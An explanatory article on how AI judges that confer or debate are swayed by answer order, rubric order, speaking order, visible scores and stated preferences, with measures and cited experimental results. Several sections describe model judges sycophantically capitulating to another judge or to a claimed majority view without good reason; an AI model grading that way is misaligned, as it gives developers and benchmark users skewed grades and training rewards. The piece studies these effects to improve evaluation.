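# Position, anchoring and sycophancy effects when AI models debate to grade answers

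## How several models grade an answer together

An AI judge is a large language model that grades a piece of work, usually another model's answer. It receives the work and instructions in its prompt and returns a verdict, which may be a choice between two answers, a score or a label. Some systems use several judges that read and respond to one another before the final grade is set. This is meant to help them catch one another's mistakes, as human examiners do when they confer. But the judges may also sway one another for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers, such as which answer came first, which judge spoke first, or what score had already been given.

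*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, represents a single judge as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item to grade, $C$ is the accompanying context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The formula is more useful when judges talk to each other. What one judge writes becomes part of the next judge's $C$ while $x$ stays the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the context.

### Why models grade answers

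Human graders are still the standard for open-ended work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are cheap but miss most of the meaning. Model judges fall between the two, and developers now use them in three main places.

AI models serve as judges in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Many of these tasks have no answer key, so a judge decides how well each system did. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticizes researchers for picking a benchmark, adopting whatever judge comes with it and reporting the numbers without questioning the evaluation. Developers who train models on machine-written text also use judges to filter out bad examples.

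The third is training, where the judge's score serves as a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common method, GRPO, in which the model in training writes several responses to one query and learns from how their rewards compare. If all the responses get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A judge that marks every response half a point too low does little harm, because the differences between rewards stay the same, but taking half a point off only one response for an irrelevant reason trains the model against that response.

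### Comparing and scoring

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical scoring prompt, in which the judge explains its reasoning and then rates the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. More careful schemes score against a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes an examination as stored judgment, because someone has already decided what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth, and has recorded those decisions in the rubric.

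Pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while single-answer scoring matters when a mark must be meaningful on its own, as in feedback to students. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys graded answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. The experiment may overstate the advantage of comparison, though, because the levels raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address. A preference alone also ranks an answer only among the others compared, without giving reasons, feedback or a grade that would still hold against a different set of answers.

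### Four ways to combine judges

**Peer discussion.** *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) borrows from classrooms in which students review one another's work. Two judges of equal standing first work alone, each reading a question and two answers. Each judge compares the answers on unsupported information, core information (what an answer must contain to settle the question) and coherence. It explains its view and ends with a line containing only the number 1 or 2, so it cannot declare a tie.

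The two judges then discuss the answers. Their prompt contains the question, both answers and both first reviews, starting with the review by the leader, the judge that speaks first. At each turn, one judge reads everything written so far, keeps or changes its preference, explains why and again ends with 1 or 2. Each judge treats the other as a reviewer. Li and colleagues capped the discussion at four turns, two per judge. The aim is for the judges to agree, and the choice they agree on is the grade.

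*ChatEval* (Chan et al., 2023) gave its judges different roles. One played a member of the general public and was told to think critically for itself. Another played a critic, whose job was to question the others' judgments and offer an alternative when two answers seemed level. Every judge read the question, both answers and the discussion so far, then scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the basic version, the judges spoke in a fixed order. In a variant meant to cancel the effect of speaking order, they all wrote at once and read one another's remarks only afterwards. A further variant added a model that summarised each round for the judges. The judges didn't have to agree at the end; *ChatEval* took a majority vote when the task called for a choice and an average when it called for a score.

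*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this design to two models, a judge and a critic, and counted only the judge's verdict. The judge scores both answers and gives its reasons. The critic then criticizes that verdict and adds its own assessment, and its prompt encourages it to disagree. The judge must consider the criticism before revising or keeping its scores, and the exchange repeats. The answer with the higher final score wins, and equal scores make a tie. The critic can therefore change the grade only by influencing the judge. The paper presents this structure as ChatEval's own, but ChatEval pooled the verdicts of all its judges. An influence on one judge affects the grade more when that judge alone decides it.

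*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a strict judge and a lenient judge discuss and score one text at a time. They grade Korean essays for content, organisation and expression, and news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with each criterion scored from 1 to 5. For the essays, the strict judge is instructed to assume flaws and give 3 or less if it finds no specific evidence of merit, and the lenient judge to give 3 or more if it finds no obvious flaw. Both score alone in the first round. In each of the next four rounds, they read each other's previous scores and reasons and can revise their own. They are instructed to accept only points they can check against the text and to keep their scores if the other judge's case is not persuasive. The final grade is the mean of their last scores.

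Averaging two judges' scores guards against severity only while both judges move equally towards each other. If the strict judge opens at 2 and the lenient judge at 4, the mean is 3, and it stays at 3 if each moves one point towards the other. If only the lenient judge moves, all the way to 2, the judges agree, but the mean falls to 2, the strict judge's opening score.

A **meta-judge** is a separate model that reads other judges' verdicts and gives the final one. In the version that Ma and colleagues tested, several judges running on different models grade the same pair of answers separately. The meta-judge then either picks the best verdict ("Select") or writes its own after reading them all ("Conclude"). The original judges never see one another's verdicts, so they can't influence each other. The verdicts can still influence the meta-judge, and Ma and colleagues shuffled their order in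 case it favoured one because of its place in the list.

### A discussion in four turns

In an invented example of a peer discussion, judges compare two answers to the question of why bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator than on the counter. Answer 1 correctly explains in two sentences that the starch in bread recrystallises as the bread ages, and that cold speeds this up. Answer 2 gives three tidy paragraphs, including advice on storage, but wrongly attributes the whole effect to drying. In the first reviews, judge A, the leader, prefers Answer 2 because it is fuller, and judge B prefers Answer 1.

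At turn one, A reads both reviews and stays with Answer 2, adding that the storage advice makes it more useful. At turn two, B stays with Answer 1 and points out that bread goes stale in a refrigerator even inside a sealed bag, where it can hardly dry out. At turn three, A switches to Answer 1, writing that B has a fair point and that Answer 1 contains the core information. At turn four, B confirms its choice, and the pair's verdict is Answer 1.

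A flip is a change of verdict from one round to the next, whatever its cause. A's flip changed its grade from wrong to right. A good argument is the obvious explanation, but five other factors could have contributed, and researchers have measured the effect of each on model judges.

*Answer order.* Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Experimenters test for it by swapping the answers and computing the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that still pick the same answer. A may have first preferred Answer 2 only because of its position. If so, B overturned a preference that would have vanished after a swap. Song and colleagues' judges read one text at a time, so answer order can't affect them.

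A led, so its review came first and B had to respond to it. If B had led, the same two opening views might have ended in a different verdict. Speaking order has no such influence when judges write simultaneously, as in a variant of ChatEval.

*Visible scores.* A and B exchanged choices and reasons but no scores. In the other discussions, each judge also reads a score before it writes its own, and that score can act as an anchor, which is an earlier score or label that pulls a new verdict towards itself. This effect is called anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65.

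*Stated preferences.* Someone outside the discussion may have said which answer they prefer. A user might mention it in passing, or the prompt might include a line saying that most people favour Answer 2, which is how Ma and colleagues test for what they call bandwagon bias. Sycophancy means moving towards a view without good reason because someone else holds it, whether that is a person outside the discussion or another judge.

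*Pressure to agree.* Every turn of a peer discussion prompts the judges to consider changing sides, and if the goal is agreement, judges who disagree can reach it only if at least one of them changes position. The wording of the prompt matters, and Song and colleagues explicitly allow their judges to keep their positions. A judge that changes sides has been persuaded if the change depends on the content of the other party's reasons and would not have followed from worse ones. If that content does not explain the change, the judge has capitulated.

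### Evidence or fitting in

People also sometimes go along with a group's wrong answer. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) had students match the lengths of lines aloud in a group whose other members had been told to give the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group in 36.8 per cent of their choices, compared with an error rate below 1 per cent in ordinary conditions.

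In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two kinds of influence that could produce such a result. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect. The two usually occur together, but a person can say what the group expects without believing it, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree.

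Deutsch and Gerard separated the two kinds of influence by keeping the wrong answers the same and changing the setting. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction, compared with 5.92 for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.47, although the lights on each student's panel showed the same answers as before. Even behind the partitions and without a prize, students made more errors than people who judged alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence.

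The distinction can be applied to models with some care. Training that rewarded agreeable answers could be enough to make a model's verdicts drift towards agreement, even if the model does not want acceptance. The distinction also does not exactly match the one between persuasion and capitulation. Suppose A moved to Answer 1 only because B had chosen it and B is usually right. That is informational influence, and perhaps a sensible policy, but it counts as capitulation because the sealed bag played no part in A's decision.

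So A's change of vote at turn three has at least four possible causes: the sealed bag, B's vote taken as evidence, a readiness to end the disagreement, or instability, meaning that A would have picked Answer 1 if asked again without B. A's own explanation can't show which it was, since a judge can write that a colleague has a fair point in any of these cases. Asch could at least interview his students afterwards, and those who had yielded in the same way gave quite different accounts. Some had concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others went along "not to spoil your results".

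The correctness of the final verdict also doesn't show whether a judge was persuaded or merely gave in, since a judge can give in to a correct verdict or be persuaded of a false one by a plausible argument. If the opening views were reversed, so that A started with Answer 1 and B with Answer 2, B could praise Answer 2's fuller explanation, A could write that B has a fair point, and the pair could settle on the wrong answer in a transcript that looks much like the original. To distinguish persuasion from giving in, an experimenter has to run the same judge again with B's reasons removed or replaced by worse ones, and see whether it still changes its verdict.

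## The order in which the answers are shown

In a pairwise comparison, one answer has to come first, and swapping the two shows whether their order affects the verdict. Each verdict should be recorded by the answer chosen, not its number, because a judge that replies "1" both times has picked a different answer each time and so contradicted itself.

Ma and colleagues define the consistency rate as

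$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(y^i = y^i_{\text{modified}})$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $y^i$ is the verdict on pair $i$ and $y^i_{\text{modified}}$ is the verdict on the same pair after the swap. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ counts 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they differ. A high rate does not make a judge right, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would score a perfect 1. Nor does a low rate show, on its own, that the judge favours a place.

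### Bias and noise

Suppose two judges, P and Q, each grade 100 pairs of answers in both orders and contradict themselves on 30, giving both a consistency rate of 0.70. On its 30 inconsistent pairs, P chose the answer shown first both times on 28 and the answer shown second both times on 2. Q's inconsistent pairs split 15 to 15. If position had no effect, a split as lopsided as P's would occur less than once in a million tries, so P has a position bias. Q looks more like a judge that could not decide. A judge that guesses at random contradicts itself on half its pairs, so guessing on about 60 pairs would produce Q's 30 evenly split contradictions. If so, about 30 of Q's consistent verdicts were also luck.

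The two judges do different damage. P gives an advantage to whichever system's answers the experimenter lists first. Q's errors fall on both systems alike, which blurs a comparison without tilting it. A second number separates them:

$$D = \frac{F - S}{F + S}$$

Here $F$ counts the pairs on which the judge chose the answer shown first in both orders, and $S$ counts those on which it chose the answer shown second in both. $D$ runs from 1 (every contradiction favours the answer shown first) to −1 (every contradiction favours the answer shown second). $D$ is 0.87 for P and 0 for Q. Researchers use several versions of this pair of measures. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the two measures position consistency and preference fairness.

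Even when $D$ is 0, Q may be erratic, or it may favour the answer shown first on coding questions and the one shown second on essays, so that the two biases cancel. Only a re-ask control, which repeats the question unchanged, would distinguish these cases.

Real judges can be more lopsided than P. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on news summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the summary in second place both times on 794 pairs and the one in first place both times on just 1, so its $D$ is almost exactly −1. The other 113 pairs followed neither pattern. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second place, by 273 pairs to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer order-dependent verdicts, 142, and a milder lean of 68 to 38.

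### Why close pairs suffer most

Statisticians have included order in models of paired comparison since at least the 1970s, as *DIAL* (2026) recounts. In the simplest version, the chance that the judge picks the answer shown first is

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(q_1 - q_2 + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the first and second answers as the judge sees them, and $b$ is its lean towards the first place. The quantity inside the brackets is in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means an even chance and larger numbers mean greater certainty.

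Suppose $b$ is 0.4. If one answer is better by 2 on this scale, the judge picks it 92 per cent of the time when it comes first and 83 per cent when it comes second, so it is the likely winner in either position. If it is better by only 0.2, the judge picks it 65 per cent of the time when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second, so the likely winner depends on the order. In this model, the order changes the likely winner exactly when the difference in quality is smaller than the lean.

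*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real judges in 2024, with position bias most pronounced when the two answers were close in quality. A test set made up mostly of pairs with a clear quality gap will therefore make a judge look more consistent than it will be when a developer uses it to choose between two similarly good systems.

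### Findings from 2023 to 2026

Later work builds on two papers from 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, which made model judges a serious alternative to people. It also documented position bias and proposed judging each pair of answers in both orders. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues) showed that swapping the answers could change the verdict, and that telling the judge to disregard the order did not remove the bias.

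Later figures vary so widely that a model's consistency rate is not very informative unless the task is also given. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had models compare pairs of student essays. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict after a swap on 13.8 per cent of pairs from one essay collection and 10.5 per cent from another. GPT-4o changed 10.4 and 17.0 per cent of its verdicts, while the small model Mistral-7B was the least stable, at 42.8 and 51.4 per cent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), however, reports that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7 per cent of pairs in one set of long texts.

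Newer judges still have this problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of chatbot replies containing advertising. On average, their verdicts failed the swap test 31.4 per cent of the time, and the best model's failed 24.4 per cent of the time. The average was 33.9 per cent when the replies did not label the advertising and 28.9 per cent when they did.

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) measured gpt-6-luna's position bias in log-odds. With its reasoning turned off, the model played a student with a given background and tastes, and chose between two tutors' answers. Swapping the order alone cannot distinguish a bias toward the first position from a bias toward the label "A" or "1", because the first answer usually has that label. Puech and colleagues therefore showed the model each comparison in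 four versions, covering both orders and both ways of assigning the labels, and sampled four choices from each.

Across five groups of simulated students, gpt-6-luna leaned towards the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48, which would mean choosing the first of two otherwise equal answers 56 to 62 per cent of the time. It also leaned towards the label A, by 0.13 to 0.23. All four versions favoured the same answer on only 54 or 55 per cent of comparisons. Many of these comparisons were close, though. Two of the authors judged 204 of them by hand and agreed on 69.6 per cent.

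### The order of a rubric

Judges that score one text at a time, like the strict and lenient judges of Song and colleagues, see only one answer, so they cannot favour the first or second. But a judge that scores against a rubric reads a list of possible scores with their descriptions, and that list also has an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated the list as a multiple-choice question. They gave each text to the judge ten times with a five-point rubric, rotating the options so that every score appeared in every place twice. A judge that based its choice only on the descriptions would pick the score in each place 20 per cent of the time.

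On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8 per cent of the time and the last 16.8 per cent. Gemma-3-27B favoured the last option, picking it 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent, while GPT-OSS-120B picked the two almost equally often. All the judges read the same prompts, so the bias comes from the model, not the layout. Telling the judges to ignore the order changed almost nothing, as Peiyi Wang and colleagues had found with older models in a different setting. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

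The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several qualities at once, such as coherence and fluency, a criterion's position in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, when Qwen3.5-9B was the judge.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each question, once with the usual rubric order and once with scores averaged over the rotated orders. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 per cent of questions. Position bias probably accounts for only part of this, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias and its top answer still changed on 21 to 38 per cent. With randomness turned off, a judge that reads the rubric in the same order ten times gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so answers often tie. Averaging over rotated orders produces fractional scores, so it may change the top answer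 as much by breaking ties as by correcting position bias.

### Whether discussion helps

Discussion with a second judge might correct the first judge's bias, and Li and colleagues report that this happened in their peer discussions. They used questions from Reddit forums, each with one answer by a person and one by GPT-3, and counted how often each judge preferred GPT-3's answer. The judges were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4.

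| Who chose | Before discussion, GPT-3's answer first | Before discussion, GPT-3's answer second | Difference before, in points | After discussion, GPT-3's answer first | After discussion, GPT-3's answer second | Difference after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57.89% | 59.46% | −1.57 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.68% | 59.46% | 14.22 | 67.11% | 58.56% | 8.55 |
| Claude | 63.16% | 64.41% | −1.25 | 55.70% | 55.41% | 0.29 |
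| GPT-4 | 54.51% | 56.37% | −1.86 | 58.27% | 58.30% | −0.03 |

GPT-3.5 is the only judge in the table with a visible position bias before discussion. It chose GPT-3's answer 14 percentage points more often when that answer came first. After discussion, the difference was about 9 points.

The row for people is a reason for caution in comparing the two columns. People's choices do not depend on where a judge's prompt places an answer, so their rate should be the same in both columns if every question appeared in both orders. Instead, the rates are 57.89 per cent, which fits 22 questions out of 38, and 59.46 per cent, which fits 22 out of 37. Together these make 44 out of 75, which matches the overall human rate that Li and colleagues give. Apparently GPT-3's answer came first on 38 questions and second on 37 others, which would mean that the columns cover different questions and no pair of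 answers was shown in both orders. With sets this small, one question changes a rate by more than 2.5 points.

The human rates allow a rough correction. GPT-3.5 exceeded the human rate by 15.8 points when GPT-3's answer came first and by nothing when it came second. Part of that excess may be a bias toward a related model's answers, which would raise the rate equally in both orders. If the two effects add up, coming first gave GPT-3's answer about 8 points before discussion and 5 points after it. That is still an improvement, but discussion itself may not be the cause. GPT-3.5's partners included Claude and GPT-4, which showed hardly any position bias in this test, and GPT-3.5 could have lost some of its own by adopting their verdicts. Li and colleagues list position bias among the limitations of peer discussion and recommend averaging over two orders or choosing the order at random.

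Ma and colleagues found the opposite. They drew 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and took another 439 from a collection based on user feedback. Four models served as judges, in nine pairings of judge and critic. Each pairing debated for three rounds, and in the swap test both the judge and the critic saw the answers in the new order. These are some of the consistency rates on MT-Bench:

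| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | a copy of itself | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o-mini | a copy of itself | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
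| DeepSeek-V3 | a copy of itself | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |

The first round of debate lowered consistency for all nine pairings on both sets of questions, by 0.094 on average. The second and third rounds did not change it significantly. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies position bias.

### More bias or more noise

Consistency clearly fell, but it is unclear why. Ma and colleagues count how many verdicts changed after the swap but don't report which place gained, so their judges could resemble either P or Q. Equal scores count as a tie, and a change from a narrow win to a tie also counts as inconsistent. Their main results and statistical appendix don't include a rerun of the debates with the prompt unchanged, which would show how often the verdict on a pair changes even without the swap.

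Random changes in the verdict could explain the whole effect. If every debate had a 7.6 per cent chance of reversing the judge's verdict, whatever the order of the answers, two debates about the same pair would reach different verdicts more often. Ignoring ties, a consistency rate of 0.772 would fall to 0.696 without any increase in position bias. A 20 per cent chance would lower it to about 0.60, close to the result with DeepSeek-V3 as critic. The critic's prompt encourages it to disagree with the judge, so some needless reversals are likely. Ma and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, almost to zero, but a small difference early in a long debate can still change the rest of it.

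Three other tests in the same paper support this reading. In each, Ma and colleagues changed something other than the order and again compared the verdicts before and after:

- They replaced one answer with a longer version that was not meant to be better. After one round of debate, consistency under this change was 0.084 lower on average than for the judge alone.
- They added a line stating that most people favoured one of the answers, the test for bandwagon bias. Judges working alone changed 22 to 31 per cent of their verdicts, and one round of debate lowered consistency by a further 0.044. There was a slight recovery in the third round.
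- They asked the models to reason through the task before assessing the answers. Debate lowered consistency under this change by 0.111, more than under the swap.

An instruction to think first favours neither answer. If debate mainly strengthened position bias, it should have reduced the judges' consistency more when the answers were swapped than when this instruction was added, but the reduction was slightly smaller. The instruction is not a perfect control, because thinking first can change a verdict for good reasons. Still, the result suggests that debate made the judges less stable in general, and the evidence that it strengthened position bias is weak.

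Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues may both be right, because they measured different things. Suppose judge P enters a discussion with 28 contradictions in favour of the first place and 2 in favour of the second, and comes out with 20 of each. It no longer favours either place, but its consistency rate has dropped from 0.70 to 0.60. Li and colleagues would report less bias, and Ma and colleagues would report more. The experiments also used different models and instructions. Li and colleagues' judges were supposed to reach agreement, whereas Ma and colleagues' critic was supposed to find fault.

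### A critic without position bias

Ma and colleagues then tried a critic whose output does not depend on the order of the answers. They made it by applying an existing method called PINE to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, and used it to criticise two of the judges. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so the first answer affects how it processes the second, but not the reverse. PINE changes the model's internals so that each answer affects how the model processes the other equally.

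With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 0.793 alone to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.814 to 0.802 and then rose to 0.821. On the user-feedback pairs, GPT-4o-mini ended at 0.815, up from 0.793 alone, but Llama ended at 0.788, down from 0.823. Both judges were much more consistent with this critic than with ordinary critics.

One explanation is that the critic pushed towards the same answer in both orders, which made the two verdicts more likely to match. Another is that the critic, an older model, was too weak to change most of the judges' verdicts. The results for the ordinary critics give the second explanation some support. DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent of the four judges on MT-Bench when it worked alone, yet as a critic it reduced the consistency of R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B the most. A critic's effect on consistency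 may depend less on how consistent it is as a judge than on how many verdicts it overturns.

### Meta-judges

Ma and colleagues' other arrangement, in which a meta-judge reads verdicts that several models reached separately, lost less consistency. Across all four tests, meta-judges were 0.014 less consistent than single judges, and on position they were no less consistent. The claim about what most people prefer swayed them slightly more than it swayed single judges, by about 0.026.

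The best result came from GPT-4o-mini on the user-feedback pairs. Its position consistency was 0.793 when it judged alone, 0.859 when it wrote its own verdict after reading three others, and 0.854 after reading four. After reading only two, it scored between 0.786 and 0.831, depending on which models had supplied them. Across all the meta-judges, writing a verdict after reading four others gave significantly better position consistency than judging alone. But this was the only significant gain among 24 such tests, and it only just passed the usual threshold, so it is weak evidence that a meta-judge improves on a good single judge.

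Adding the PINE model's verdict to the pool made little difference. Meta-judges that had to select one verdict chose PINE's less often than they would have by chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that meta-judges may prefer compelling explanations and fail to recognise an unbiased verdict. They also acknowledge that PINE may have been at a disadvantage because of the age of its underlying model.

### What swapping removes and what it leaves

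The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, as is done to measure the bias, and combine the results. In the model with a lean $b$ towards the first answer, the log-odds in favour of an answer are $q + b$ when it comes first and $q - b$ when it comes second, where $q$ is its advantage in quality. The average of the two is $q$, because the lean cancels.

How much it helps to judge each pair in both orders depends on the judge and on how the two verdicts are combined. Shibata and Miyamura kept a verdict if both orders agreed and otherwise counted the pair as a tie. They then turned the comparisons into essay scores and measured their agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On one set of essays, the correction raised Mistral-7B's agreement from 0.510 to 0.536. GPT-4o, whose verdicts rarely changed with the order, went from 0.648 to 0.645. The second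 reading doubles the computation without improving a judge that is already consistent.

Counting contradictions as ties also discards information. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90 per cent probability of being better when it comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict and count as a tie, but the average probability is 67.5 per cent, which favours that answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two approaches with Llama-3.1-8B as judge. On one benchmark, combining the verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7 per cent, with half a point for each tie, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1 per cent. Forcing a choice on pairs with conflicting verdicts produces a definite winner even when there is little ground for one. Reporting the average probability avoids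 this and was just as accurate.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders removes a constant lean toward one position, but not the disagreement specific to each comparison, as Puech and colleagues point out. For example, a judge might notice an error in one answer only if it has read the other answer first. The average of its two verdicts no longer depends on the order, but it lies halfway between a verdict that accounts for the error and one that misses it.

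Choosing the order at random for each pair takes less computation, because the judge reads each pair only once. Over a large benchmark, the order favors neither system, though it may still make any single verdict wrong. This may be good enough for ranking two systems, but it is less satisfactory in training, where the model learns from each individual reward.

When judges confer, the whole discussion has to run twice, once with the answers in each order, to correct for answer order. Swapping the answers only for the final verdict is not enough, because the earlier remarks already reflect the original order. Running the discussion twice does not remove any advantage a judge gets from speaking first.

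## The order in which the judges speak

Li and colleagues found that when two AI judges discussed the Reddit questions, the leader, which speaks first, was less likely to change its verdict than the follower, which replies. They called this the discussion ordering effect.

They looked at what each judge did when the other disagreed with it. *Opinion altering* means that a judge changes its preference during the discussion. For example, the leader picks Answer 1 at turn one, the follower picks Answer 2 at turn two, and the leader moves to Answer 2 at turn three. *Opinion holding* means that a judge keeps its preference, as when the leader in this example picks Answer 1 again at turn three. In the discussion about stale bread, judge A was a leader that altered its opinion, which is unusual.

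The 2023 versions of GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 all changed their opinions much more often as followers than as leaders. In discussions that began with a disagreement, GPT-4 never changed its opinion as leader, and Claude changed its opinion twice, both times in discussions with GPT-3.5.

Some models were also firmer than others. Across both speaking positions, GPT-4 held its opinion in 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to hold their opinions, though holding an opinion doesn't make it correct. Rates would be easier to compare than these totals, because a model can hold its opinion only when another judge disagrees with it.

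The method of counting may also exaggerate the difference between leaders and followers. Both judges can read each other's first reviews before either speaks. A leader persuaded by the follower's review can therefore switch at turn one, which leaves no disagreement to count. Li and colleagues state their finding for leaders that keep their own view at the first turn. Those leaders have already read the opposing review without switching, so they are probably less likely than the average follower to switch later.

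### Speaking first and being listed first

The leader's first review always appeared above the follower's in the prompt, so changing the leader also changed the order of the reviews. The leader's advantage could come from opening the discussion or from having its review listed first, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) varied only the position of each answer in the list that the models read. In their main tests, ten copies of a model answered a question separately, read one another's answers and then revised their own. All ten wrote at the same time, so none spoke first. The final answers were right more often when the correct views were listed last. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8 per cent with the correct views last and 70.4 per cent with the usual arrangement. GPT-4o-mini scored 90.4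 per cent with the correct views last and 87.2 per cent with the usual arrangement, and the stronger qwen-plus scored 94.0 per cent either way. In a further test with Qwen models, later views had more influence even when they were wrong.

If Li and colleagues' judges also gave more weight to later text, listing the leader's review first would have reduced the leader's influence, and the true effect of speaking first would be larger than it looks. That is only a guess, because the models are different and GPT-3.5 tended to favour the first of two answers. A proper test would need four discussions of each pair of answers, with each judge leading twice, once with its own review listed first and once with it listed second.

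### Whether the better judge should lead

Li and colleagues' results do not support a general rule that the more accurate judge should lead, even if leaders usually keep their views. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched human preferences on 140 questions.

| Judges | Stronger judge alone | Weaker judge alone | Stronger judge leads | Weaker judge leads | Random leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
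| GPT-4 and Claude | 0.729 | 0.671 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0.729 | 0.579 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.731 |
| Claude and GPT-3.5 | 0.671 | 0.579 | 0.671 | 0.700 | 0.686 |

GPT-4 and Claude did slightly better together when GPT-4 spoke first. But when GPT-3.5 was paired with either of them, the pair did better if GPT-3.5 spoke first. When GPT-4 spoke before GPT-3.5, their joint verdict was a little worse than GPT-4's verdict alone.

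These differences are small. On 140 questions, 0.714 is 100 correct verdicts and 0.750 is 105. A weak leader might also do no harm, because GPT-3.5 held its opinion less often than the other models, and when it led, its stronger partner had the last of the four turns. A leader that holds its opinion improves the grade only if it is right on the questions where the judges disagree.

### When the speakers decide among themselves

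The advantage of opening also appears outside grading. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a controversial topic, with no separate judge, until one convinced the other. The opener won 68 or 69 per cent of the time with Llama 3.1 405B, 66 per cent with GPT-OSS 120B and 58 to 62 per cent with Mistral 24B. The ranges cover openers who argued for the proposition and openers who argued against it, so the advantage does not come from one side being easier to defend. Many of the debates included a participant told to be rude, because the study was mainly about rudeness, but the opener's advantage did not depend on it.

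Larger groups show a similar pattern. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one answer multiple-choice questions as a group. In every round, the stronger model spoke either first (strong-weak-weak) or last (weak-weak-strong). After four rounds, a majority vote on the models' last answers decided the result. The experiment used 798 questions and ten combinations of models. The stronger model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weaker ones included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and two Mistral models.

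To measure influence, the experimenters first asked each model the question alone. Let $a_S$ be the stronger model's answer, $a_W$ the weaker model's and $a_F$ the group's final answer. They counted only questions on which $a_S$ and $a_W$ differed and the group ended with one of the two. On those questions, the stronger model's influence is

$$I_S = \frac{n(a_F = a_S)}{n(a_F = a_S) + n(a_F = a_W)}$$

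where $n$ is the number of questions that fit the condition in brackets. If the group adopted the stronger model's answer on 36 of 45 such questions, its influence would be 80 per cent and the weaker side's 20 per cent. Using the answers that the models gave alone is important, because in a sequential discussion only the very first remark is free of influence from the others.

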